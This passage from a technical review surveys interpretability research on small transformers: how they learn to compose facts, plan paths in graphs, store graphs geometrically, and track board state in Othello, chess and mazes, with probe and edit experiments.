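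They explain this by how much the network has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything must store about 274,000 two-hop answers as well as the 40,000 facts. A network that chains facts needs to store at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and stronger weight decay made generalisation happen earlier.

### Why composition failed and comparison succeeded

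Wang and colleagues traced the computation with activation patching and the "logit lens", which applies the output layer to an intermediate activation to see which token scores highest. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the residual stream at the first relation's position holds the bridge, and the stream at the second relation's position holds that relation. The upper layers combine the two to look up the second fact.

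The logit lens could already recover the bridge at layer 5 before the network generalised. Changing the activation there had little effect on the answer at that point, but the effect grew during grokking. Reading out the activations alone would therefore have revealed the bridge long before it had much effect on the answer.

This circuit needs one copy of the facts in the lower layers for the first hop and another in the upper layers for the second. Storing a fact in the upper layers reduces training loss only if the fact occurs as a second hop, which isolated facts never do during training. When a query used isolated facts, the network still found the right bridge but could not complete the second lookup.

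The researchers also trained networks to compare two entities on an attribute, for example to tell whether one was younger than, older than or the same age as the other. There were 1,000 entities, each with a value for each of 20 attributes. This time the networks generalised to isolated facts as well. They looked up both values in the lower layers, each at its own entity's position, and compared them in the upper layers. Neither lookup depended on the other, so one copy of the facts was enough.

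In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' values and gave only a sample of their comparisons with other entities. The network compared pairs of these entities with 99.3% accuracy. When queried directly for the missing values, it also got most of them right, although training had never required it to output them.

### Changing the layers or the data

If networks fail to compose isolated facts because their upper layers lack a copy of those facts, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should let them do it. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, and accuracy on isolated facts rose, though slowly. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) used the same kind of data with a network that runs one four-layer block repeatedly, and it also attributes the generalisation to weight sharing. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports gains from a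 modified looped design, including on three-hop queries.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and changed the data. The head is the first token of a single fact, but the bridge in a two-hop query forms one position later, at the first relation. They therefore added a second version of every fact, with a placeholder token that aligns it with the second hop. This added no new combinations, but on a graph of 200 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect.

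They then removed parts of the new training data:

- With only the isolated facts in the shifted format, the network did not learn to combine them.
- With all the other facts and some of the isolated ones in that format, it succeeded on part of the test.
- Without any two-hop examples, it could not combine facts of either kind.

The first result complicates the storage explanation, because having isolated facts appear in the second-hop position was not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the network to process isolated facts the same way as facts it was trained to combine.

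An ablation can show which mechanisms a finished network uses. As these experiments show, the main advantage of controlled training is that researchers can also retrain the network with one change to the data or the architecture, which can show why it learned those mechanisms. A network's failure to learn a task is harder to interpret because it applies only to the training conditions the researchers tried. For example, Wang and colleagues traced the failure on isolated facts to the transformer's lack of shared memory between layers, but arranging the same facts differently removed the failure.

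Results from artificial facts can also mislead. Ordinary text repeats a fact in many wordings and positions, often next to its consequences, so it may contain few facts as isolated as these. Random facts also lack the regularities that could help a network predict them. Simplified entity names were mostly harmless. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-token name, with many entities sharing a first or last name, generalisation came later but followed the same pattern.

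The failure also appears with questions phrased in English. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked models for the birthday of a person's friend, using a set of 100,000 people. For people left out of the combined training examples, models rarely gave the right date in most settings, even when they could name the friend and knew the friend's birthday. Two-hop questions are also difficult in general pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found the first signs of success only with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

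### A path that is easy only in reverse

Longer chains raise the question of whether next-token training can teach a network to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on path-star graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a centre:

```
      4 → 9 → 2
     /
    7
     \
      5 → 1 → 8
```

The prompt lists the edges in random order, followed by the start, 7, and a goal, here 8. The answer is the path 7, 5, 1, 8. The edges at the centre don't show which arm leads to 8, but the path is easy to find by working backwards from 8, because only 1 leads to 8 and only 5 leads to 1.

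Standard training uses teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct answer so far at every step. To predict 1 after 5, the network only has to find the edge that starts at 5. An induction circuit can do this, and the network soon predicts every node after the first arm node this way, so training on those nodes no longer helps it learn to plan.

The network now has to learn the whole backward search from its errors on one token, the 5. If the search takes l steps and the network could perform any of c operations at each, it would have to find the right sequence among c^l possibilities, and a sequence with one wrong step is no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

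The researchers trained networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With d arms, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as picking an arm at random. This held for transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and for Mamba, a different kind of sequence model. When given the first node of a randomly chosen arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

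Training on the reversed answer, from goal to start, greatly improved accuracy, so these architectures can represent the solution and learn it when the order is favourable. In another test, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier part of the answer during training, which made the shortcut impossible. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not fit the training data.

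Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed only the training objective. Their networks predicted several future tokens at once during training, each with a separate output layer, but generated one token at a time when tested. On star graphs with two arms, predicting two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy after 500,000 training examples, while ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% however much data was used.

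They also tried binary trees, where the path can branch at every node and the shortcut no longer works. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger networks, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so the shortcut is only part of the problem.

Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction gives the first layer a separate training signal. This layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it. The method resembles the backward chaining that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a transformer trained on trees. An eight-layer network trained on stars with five arms had similar attention patterns.

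### Learning to search as graphs grow

The training graphs matter as well as the objective. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a path through a directed graph without cycles. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly how many steps a network must search to tell the right branch from the others. Random graphs seldom require more than one or two steps, so the researchers also built a balanced dataset in which all lookaheads were equally common and simple heuristics did not work.

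They trained identical six-layer networks on 883 million examples from each source. The network trained on random graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some that had occurred in its training data. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on every test. A third network, trained on stars of varying sizes, did reasonably well on the balanced graphs. This suggests that a network can learn the hard first step in Bachmann and Nagarajan's task given far more examples and some shorter arms to start with, though the two set-ups differ in other ways.

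Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation of the successful networks on 2,000 inputs. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. If the set for node 1 contains node 3, and the set for node 3 contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. Each layer updates all positions in parallel. At best the sets double in size at each layer, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbed one edge per layer. The analysis found this algorithm in almost all examples for the trained networks, but not in an untrained control.

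The networks did not always merge the largest sets available, because training never required it. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero for networks with eight layers. With graphs fixed at 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed. Letting networks write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, reduced the number of layers required, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. However, their evidence comes from small networks, and they allow that much larger ones, or training that moves from easy to hard graphs, might succeed.

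Training examples that are too hard for a network's depth can make it learn a worse method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that decide whether two nodes are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this exactly if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers. Training graphs within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many edges each node has. When they removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm.

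The form of the written steps also affects performance. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained a three-layer transformer to find shortest paths after writing out its working. With the same number of training tokens, long depth-first workings led to better results on new graphs than the most efficient workings, even though the network trained on them saw about a third fewer graphs. Repeating steps to make the efficient workings longer did not help. The researchers suggest that depth-first steps are easier to predict one at a time, based on a correlation with the network's confidence.

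### One large graph, stored as a table or as a map

All of these search networks received a new graph in every prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) used a single path-star graph throughout training and never showed it in the prompt. The network learned the graph's edges one at a time, in both directions. It was also trained to give the full path to the end of an arm for 75% of the arms, then tested on the rest.

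When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network to memorise a graph with 10,000 arms and about 50,000 nodes, its accuracy on new arms reached up to 100%. When the graph was in the prompt instead, the same kind of network performed at chance with only two arms. The network that memorised the graph could solve the task even when it was trained on only the edges and the first node of each path, which is the token that networks given the graph in the prompt could not learn.

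The result is puzzling if the network stores edges in a lookup table. In such a table, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. The score for v as a neighbour of u is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

It is high for neighbours and close to zero for all other pairs. To get from the end of an arm to its first node, the network would have to learn to apply the table once per step, which is the same hard search as before.

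The alternative is to arrange the vectors themselves so that

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

reflects distance in the graph. Take a chain A–B–C–D and give the nodes the coordinates 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. These numbers come from an eigenvector of a matrix that describes the chain's edges. The scores from A are then:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometry, one coordinate | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.43 |

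A and D never occur together in training, but their score shows that they are far apart. With a single coordinate, though, the scores are imprecise. B and C score −0.07 even though they are neighbours, so the network needs more coordinates to recover every edge. In a path-star graph, the nodes of one arm can cluster together, and the network can then replace a search of many steps with a single comparison, picking the neighbour of the centre that lies closest to the goal.

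In the trained networks, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm were closer to each other than to those of other arms, including for arms the network had not practised. Networks trained only on edges had the same structure. To test whether the structure matters, the researchers kept the node vectors fixed, and networks then failed at the path task.

It is unclear why the geometry forms. In small networks, the same architecture could store all the edges as a table when its node vectors were frozen, so a lack of capacity does not force a geometry. The table is not harder to find either, since wide networks learned it in two training steps and the geometry in about 100. For sparse graphs such as these, the table takes up at most about twice as much space as the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the geometry in two-layer networks to training's tendency to favour the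 eigenvectors that describe a graph's overall shape. They do not settle why it forms in deeper networks, where the table and the geometry compete.

The contrast with graphs in the prompt does not mean that networks search better from memory, because a network can fit its vectors to one stored graph over thousands of passes through the data, whereas reading a new graph each time requires a procedure that works for any labels. Learning the edges in both directions was also critical for large stored graphs. On trees that branch at every node, networks scored above chance, but this was much harder to achieve when whole branches were missing from the practice paths.

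Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested only symbolic graphs and small to medium-sized networks, and they do not know whether ordinary facts produce the same geometry. They consider a lookup table a sufficient description for unrelated facts. They suspect that a geometry makes connected facts harder to edit individually, because the vectors that encode a fact also encode its relations to many others.

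## Reading and editing the board in game-playing models

The graphs in the previous section stayed the same while the networks answered. In a board game, the latent state is the board position, which changes with every move, and a network trained on lists of moves never receives it as input. To predict legal moves, the network has to either track the board in some form or use a method that doesn't require it.

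*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using chess to study how language models track state, since researchers know the exact position at every step. It tested transformers through their outputs, using prompts in chess notation that reveal which squares a model's predictions put the pieces on. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked for a representation of the board inside the network. It used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise.

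### A network that receives only moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8-by-8 board, and two players take turns adding a disc. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour may depend on much of the game so far.

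Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads per layer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move is one token naming a square, and there are 60 tokens because the four central squares are filled at the start. The data does not specify that C5 is next to C6, that there are two players, or that discs change colour.

In games it had not seen, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy and 5.17% for a network trained on a much smaller set of championship games.

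To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opens with C5 from the training data. There are only four possible openings, so this cut off a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the rest had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole games. The test is weaker evidence against memorising positions, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

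### Finding the board with probes

The researchers next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The MLP probe does far better on the trained networks than on the random one, so its success does not come from the probe's capacity alone. The linear probe does only a little better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

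Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and not as black or white, as the earlier linear probes had assumed. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

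A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can only add up weighted terms, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. An MLP probe can compute the product, so it could find the colours. The linear probe could still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of all squares over a game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76% of the time, and the linear probes for colour scored close to that.

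The relative labels also suit the task. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the model can use the same computation for both players. Both teams also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and therefore to one player's moves.

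Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square is empty unless its name has appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass this information along. A probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy just before those heads act and 98.9% just after. Determining which player owns each disc is harder, because the network must account for discs that have changed colour.

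A demanding baseline is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, which can be derived from the move list. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the original network against baselines of this kind and concluded that the case for a world model is strongest with the relative labels. It also found that the network's top move was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% after a player had passed. The move list does not mark passes, so after a pass the number of moves no longer determines whose turn it is.

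### One edit, worked through

To test whether the network uses the board state that the probes read, the researchers edited that state inside the network and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Suppose Black opens with C5, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. The move traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White moves next. The left-hand board shows the real position, with White's legal moves marked by asterisks:

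```
   Real board               Edited board

     3  4  5  6               3  4  5  6
B    .  .  .  .          B    .  .  *  .
C    .  *  ●  *          C    .  *  ●  .
D    .  ●  ●  .          D    *  ●  ○  .
E    .  ○  ●  *          E    .  ○  ●  *
F    .  .  .  .          F    .  .  *  .
```

White has only the disc on E4, and can trap a black disc by playing C4, C6 or E6. If researchers change D5 from black to white inside the network but leave its input list of moves unchanged, C6 should become illegal, because there is no longer a black disc between it and E4. B5, D3 and F5 should become legal, because each traps a black disc against D5. C4 and E6 should stay legal.

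No game can reach the edited position, because playing C5 always turns D5 black. The network can't have learned the five correct moves from a game that led there. If it still produces them, the later layers must be using the edited board to compute them.

Li and colleagues made such edits with the MLP probe. They ran the network on a partial game up to a middle layer and adjusted the activations at the last position until the probe reported the new board:

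x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's output is from the new board, and α sets the step size. The researchers repeated the edit at every later layer because the next layer often partly restored the old board.

They then compared the network's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. In the example, N is five. If the edit had no effect on the network's predictions, C6 would stay in the top five and displace at least one legal move, giving at least two errors.

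After the edits, the network's predictions closely matched the altered board, even for positions that cannot occur in play. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 edits to positions that can occur, compared with 2.68 without an edit. For 1,000 positions that cannot occur, they averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit.

With the relative labels, Nanda and colleagues could replace the repeated adjustments with simple steering, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square at each layer. In the example above, White is about to move, so the edit pushes D5 towards "mine". Changing a disc's owner this way averaged 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc by pushing its square towards "empty" averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit. Adding a vector is much simpler than optimising against an MLP, so the edit is less likely to produce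 the desired output by some unusual route.

Li and colleagues used the same approach to find which squares matter for a particular move. They edited the squares one at a time and recorded how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was predicting good moves.

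### Where the board is present but unused

Hazineh and colleagues found cases in which a probe could read the board but edits had little effect. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on the game that continued with the second move. They replaced the activations at a single layer with ones that matched the board after the first move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its scores should resemble those it gives after the first move.

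Editing the board worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two of eight layers, it had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. It also failed in single-layer networks, where the probe was still about 91% accurate. A network with four layers and one head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one, so a network does not have to be large to use its board representation.

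The position of the edit may explain these failures. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, and the network needs further layers to check them. After the last layer, only the output weights remain, and they just add up contributions. Li and colleagues similarly suggested that their own edits did worse when they started late because the network had too little computation left to respond. At the end, the board is inert, in Lepori and colleagues' terms, and may still be readable simply because layers add to the residual stream and nothing has removed it.

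Late in the game, the network seems to have another way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probes read every square correctly, and the first at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. This remained true when the researchers looked only at the squares needed to make those moves legal.

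As the board fills up, more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough for the network. But it still used its internal representation of the board, since edits to it in the second half of the game reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction first and later refines it using the board.

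### Seven other language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all of them predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Prior training on ordinary text often made them worse, especially when they had few games to train on. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

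The researchers tested whether different models had learned similar representations, rather than probing for the board. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how well the two sets lined up. For models trained on random games, the average cosine similarity was between about 73% and 97%, where 100% means the vectors point in the same direction.

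Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes and edits, but that is hard to accept. The models compared had been trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 24–38% of the time. Their representations could also be similar because both models encode the last move or the stage of the game. Without labels for the squares, or edits, the similarity does not show that the models share a representation of the board or that they use it.

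### Chess and the strength of the players

The edits to Othello-GPT worked on a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the same techniques gave poor results on the network trained on human games. He suspected that this network had seen too few games, and turned to chess, for which he could download 16 million human games.

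Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer transformer to predict these games one character at a time. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because none of 100 sampled games matched a training game by the tenth turn.

A linear probe on the larger network classified each square into one of 13 categories, either empty or one of six piece types for each player. It was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen again labeled pieces "mine" or "yours", using separate probes for White's moves and Black's.

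For the edits, he picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. If the edit works, the network should choose a move that is legal without the piece. The edits raised the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. Despite the improvement, the edits were imprecise, because deleting one pawn also made the probe less certain about the others.

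The choice of layer mattered in chess as well. The smaller network made legal moves on the altered board 85.5% of the time after an edit to one middle layer, 42.5% after an edit to only the last layer, and 41.0% without any edit.

Player strength is another hidden variable in human games that random games lack. Although the network was never given player ratings, a probe classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Estimating player strength should help the network predict the next move, since strong and weak players make different moves.

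Karvonen then subtracted the average activation in weak players' games from the average in strong players' games, and added the resulting vector to the network. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the vector cut it to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the score much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%. A likely reason is that random moves look like bad play, and the network had learned to follow bad play with more bad play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as weak.

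In this case, the model's performance depended on both its ability and its estimate of who was playing. Steering it towards strong play recovered ability it already had. The result also extends the idea of latent state beyond the board to the people whose moves produced the data.

### Mazes

In maze tasks, the prompt describes the whole layout, so the network does not have to infer a hidden board. The prompt lists every connection between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by a start and a target, and the network has to write out the path between them. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that a linear probe could reconstruct the entire maze from the residual stream at a single token. They also identified attention heads that help the network choose a valid next cell.

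Early attempts to edit a model's internal representation of the maze with linear probes failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues succeeded with a different method in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024). They studied two networks, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, first-layer attention heads attend from each semicolon to the two cells just before it, gathering the connection between those cells at the semicolon's position.

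The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits each activation into a small number of active features. In Terry, each connection had one feature. In Stan, each connection had two, a general one for semicolons and one specific to the connection. Spies and colleagues think the earlier edits failed because editing along a probe's direction for a connection would also have altered the general feature.

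Switching on the feature for a connection could make the network plan a path through a passage that was not in the prompt. Switching a feature off was less reliable. In Stan, adding a connection worked 35% of the time, and removing one never worked. The removal test required mazes with more connections than those Stan was trained on, and Stan could not solve such mazes even without an edit.

The successful additions are more surprising because Stan failed on mazes with extra connections when they appeared in the prompt, yet it could sometimes use an extra connection that the researchers added internally. Stan failed on the longer prompts because it had learned a separate vector for each position in the text and had not been trained on the later positions. These failures therefore did not mean that the path-finding part of the network could not handle the maze.

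### The bag-of-heuristics objection

None of these experiments explains how the network works out the board in the first place. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends a 2024 analysis in which Lin and colleagues found that individual neurons follow narrow rules about particular squares, instead of a single procedure that checks each line from the latest move and changes the colour of any trapped discs. The objection is that Othello-GPT has a "bag of heuristics" and no real model of the game.

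One neuron in an early layer, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. These squares lie in one column. The rule is correct if the move on A4 trapped discs on B4 and C4, because the opponent must then also have a disc on D4. But the rule does not check who owned the discs. If the player trapped discs along a different line instead, the rule can be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it. The rule also covers only this column, so a similar move elsewhere on the board needs another rule.

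Neurons in later layers detect patterns that make a move legal. On the real board in the example above, White can legally play E6 because it is empty, E5 is "yours" and E4 is "mine". A neuron that detects this pattern can raise the score of E6.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (the sixth of eight, since numbering starts at zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the matching trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons, especially in layers 5 and 6.

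Singh and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether the neurons do what their rules suggest. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons for one of them. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with that pattern and 7.9% of positions with the other pattern. The neurons are fairly specific, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them.

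The rules describe an important part of the network but not all of it. More than half the neurons in layer 5 do not fit a short rule, though some of these may follow rules too long for the trees to express. Singh and colleagues also point to 2025 work by Maar that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits do not consist of such local rules.

### Does a patchwork count as a world model?

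On one view, a network that has learned each case of trapping discs in Othello separately does not have a world model, because a world model has to include the rules by which the world changes as well as its current state. A person who understands Othello has one rule for trapping discs and can apply it anywhere, including on a larger board. The network has no such general rule. It will be right in positions its separate rules cover and may be wrong in others, and we can't tell which positions those are from a probe's accuracy on ordinary games. A short computer program would make no illegal moves, whereas Othello-GPT still makes a few after training on 20 million games.

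The other answer is that the objection confuses the board with the method of computing it. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doesn't specify how a network must compute the state it represents. Othello-GPT meets that definition, and the edits show that its internal board also causally affects its predictions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network that keeps an internal model of a changing external state.

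Defenders can also point out that the patchwork of rules differs from a lookup table, which would match each list of moves to its legal continuations without representing the board. In Othello-GPT, many rules contribute to one shared description of the board, and later neurons detect patterns in that description. This is why changing a single square in it can add some moves and remove others, as in the worked example.

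The network's architecture makes a patchwork of local rules hard to avoid. A game lasts up to 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, and Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take one layer per move. The network therefore has to compute the effects of many moves in parallel, and even an exact way of doing this might look like a large collection of local checks. Some of the neurons' rules are also the rules of Othello written out square by square, since a move is legal if any one of several lines has the right pattern.

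The success of edits on impossible boards shows that the network doesn't only recall whole games or positions. It doesn't show that the network uses a general procedure, because an impossible board still consists mostly of ordinary lines of discs, and a network that recombines separate rules for each line could handle it equally well.

The patchwork of local rules is compatible with a "world model" in the sense used here, because researchers can recover the board from the network and the network uses it to choose moves. But the patchwork is a serious objection to the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form. Probes and edits on ordinary games can't establish that claim. Establishing it requires tests where local rules and a general procedure would give different results, such as on disc configurations missing from the training data.

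## Changing the rules to see when a model keeps the state

The Othello networks described so far all learned the standard game, so they can't show whether a network would track the board in any such game or only when the rules make moves hard to predict without it. Researchers can test this by changing the game while keeping the architecture and training method fixed.

Brodjian and colleagues trained the same transformer on four versions of Othello, which differ in where a player may place a disc and in whether trapped discs change colour:

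- **Standard:** the ordinary rules of Othello.
- **Adjacent:** a player may place a disc next to any of their own, including diagonally. Trapped discs still change colour, but this happens to only 0.27 discs per move, compared with 2.2 in the standard game.
- **Adjacent, no flips:** the placement rule is the same, but discs never change colour.
- **Standard, no flips:** each move must trap a disc, but the trapped discs keep their colour.

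All four networks predicted moves almost as well as the rules allow, so weak prediction can't explain the differences between them.

### Three ways to edit and two ways to score

The researchers took games after 20 moves, changed the colour of one disc, and worked out the legal moves on the new board. They then tried three ways of making the same change inside the network.

The linear edit makes the smallest change to an activation z that gets a linear probe to report the new board s*. If the probe computes f(z) = Wz + b, the edited activation is

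z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z))

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and α = 1 makes the probe report exactly s*. The gradient edit uses an MLP probe, as in the original Othello-GPT experiments. The third method, the inverse map, reverses the direction of a probe. It is a small network trained to predict the activation from the board, and its output replaces the whole activation at one layer.

The Edit Index scores only the squares whose legality should change:

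Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old is the distance from the network's prediction to the correct answer for the original board, and d_new is the distance to the correct answer for the edited one. If the prediction is three times as far from the old answer as from the new one, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index runs from −1, when the prediction still matches the old answer, to +1, when it matches the new one.

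Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, so it catches edits that make the intended change but damage the rest of it. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the error after the edit to the error without it, with both errors measured against the edited board. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

Many experiments measure only how much an edit changes a model's predictions. This is a weaker test than the Edit Index, which also measures whether the prediction moved to the right answer. For example, Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied a transformer that had learned to simulate the Atari game Breakout. Pushing its activations harder along a probe's direction changed its predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, but a harder push in almost any direction could have the same effect.

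### Perfect decoding, failed edits

The table shows how well linear probes recovered the board (probe skill), followed by the Edit Index for each method. Probe skill is 0 for a probe that always predicts a square's most common state and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Rules | Skill: list of moves | Skill: random network | Skill: trained network | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
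| Standard | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The network with the most readable board was the hardest to edit. In standard Othello without flips, a probe recovers the board perfectly even from a network with random weights, because a disc's square determines its colour. The four starting discs alternate in colour like the squares of a chessboard. To trap a disc, a player needs to place a new disc next to it and already have one on its other side, which continues the alternating pattern. All discs along a diagonal have the same colour, so no player can trap a disc there. Every game therefore fills in the same chessboard pattern in a different order.

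The network can predict legal moves in this game without representing colour. A square that belongs to the current player is legal if it is empty and the next two squares in some row or column direction are occupied. An edit that recolours one disc creates a situation that never occurs in training, so training did not require the network to learn what should follow. The probe succeeds because it can compute the colours from which squares are full and whose turn it is.

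The adjacent game without flips is harder to explain, because its legal moves do depend on the discs' colours. A disc always keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so the network could look up that move whenever it needs the colour, without assembling a board. Writing the inverse map's edit both at the current move and at the move that placed the disc raised the edit's index to +0.40, which fits this explanation.

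This network could be edited. Fitting the inverse map only to positions after 20 moves raised its index to +0.86. The same map also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. These edits worked even though no game without flips can reach a board with a single recoloured disc, so the earlier edits did not fail because their target boards were unreachable.

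Edits made with the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth of the eight layers, which suggests that the standard network builds a board around its middle layers and then computes moves from it. When the researchers stopped the last two layers from reading earlier positions in the sequence, the loss rose by only 0.013 nats (the unit of the training loss). Blocking the last four layers raised it by more than 0.258. By about the fifth layer, the network has gathered most of what it needs from the history.

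### Discs seen through rays

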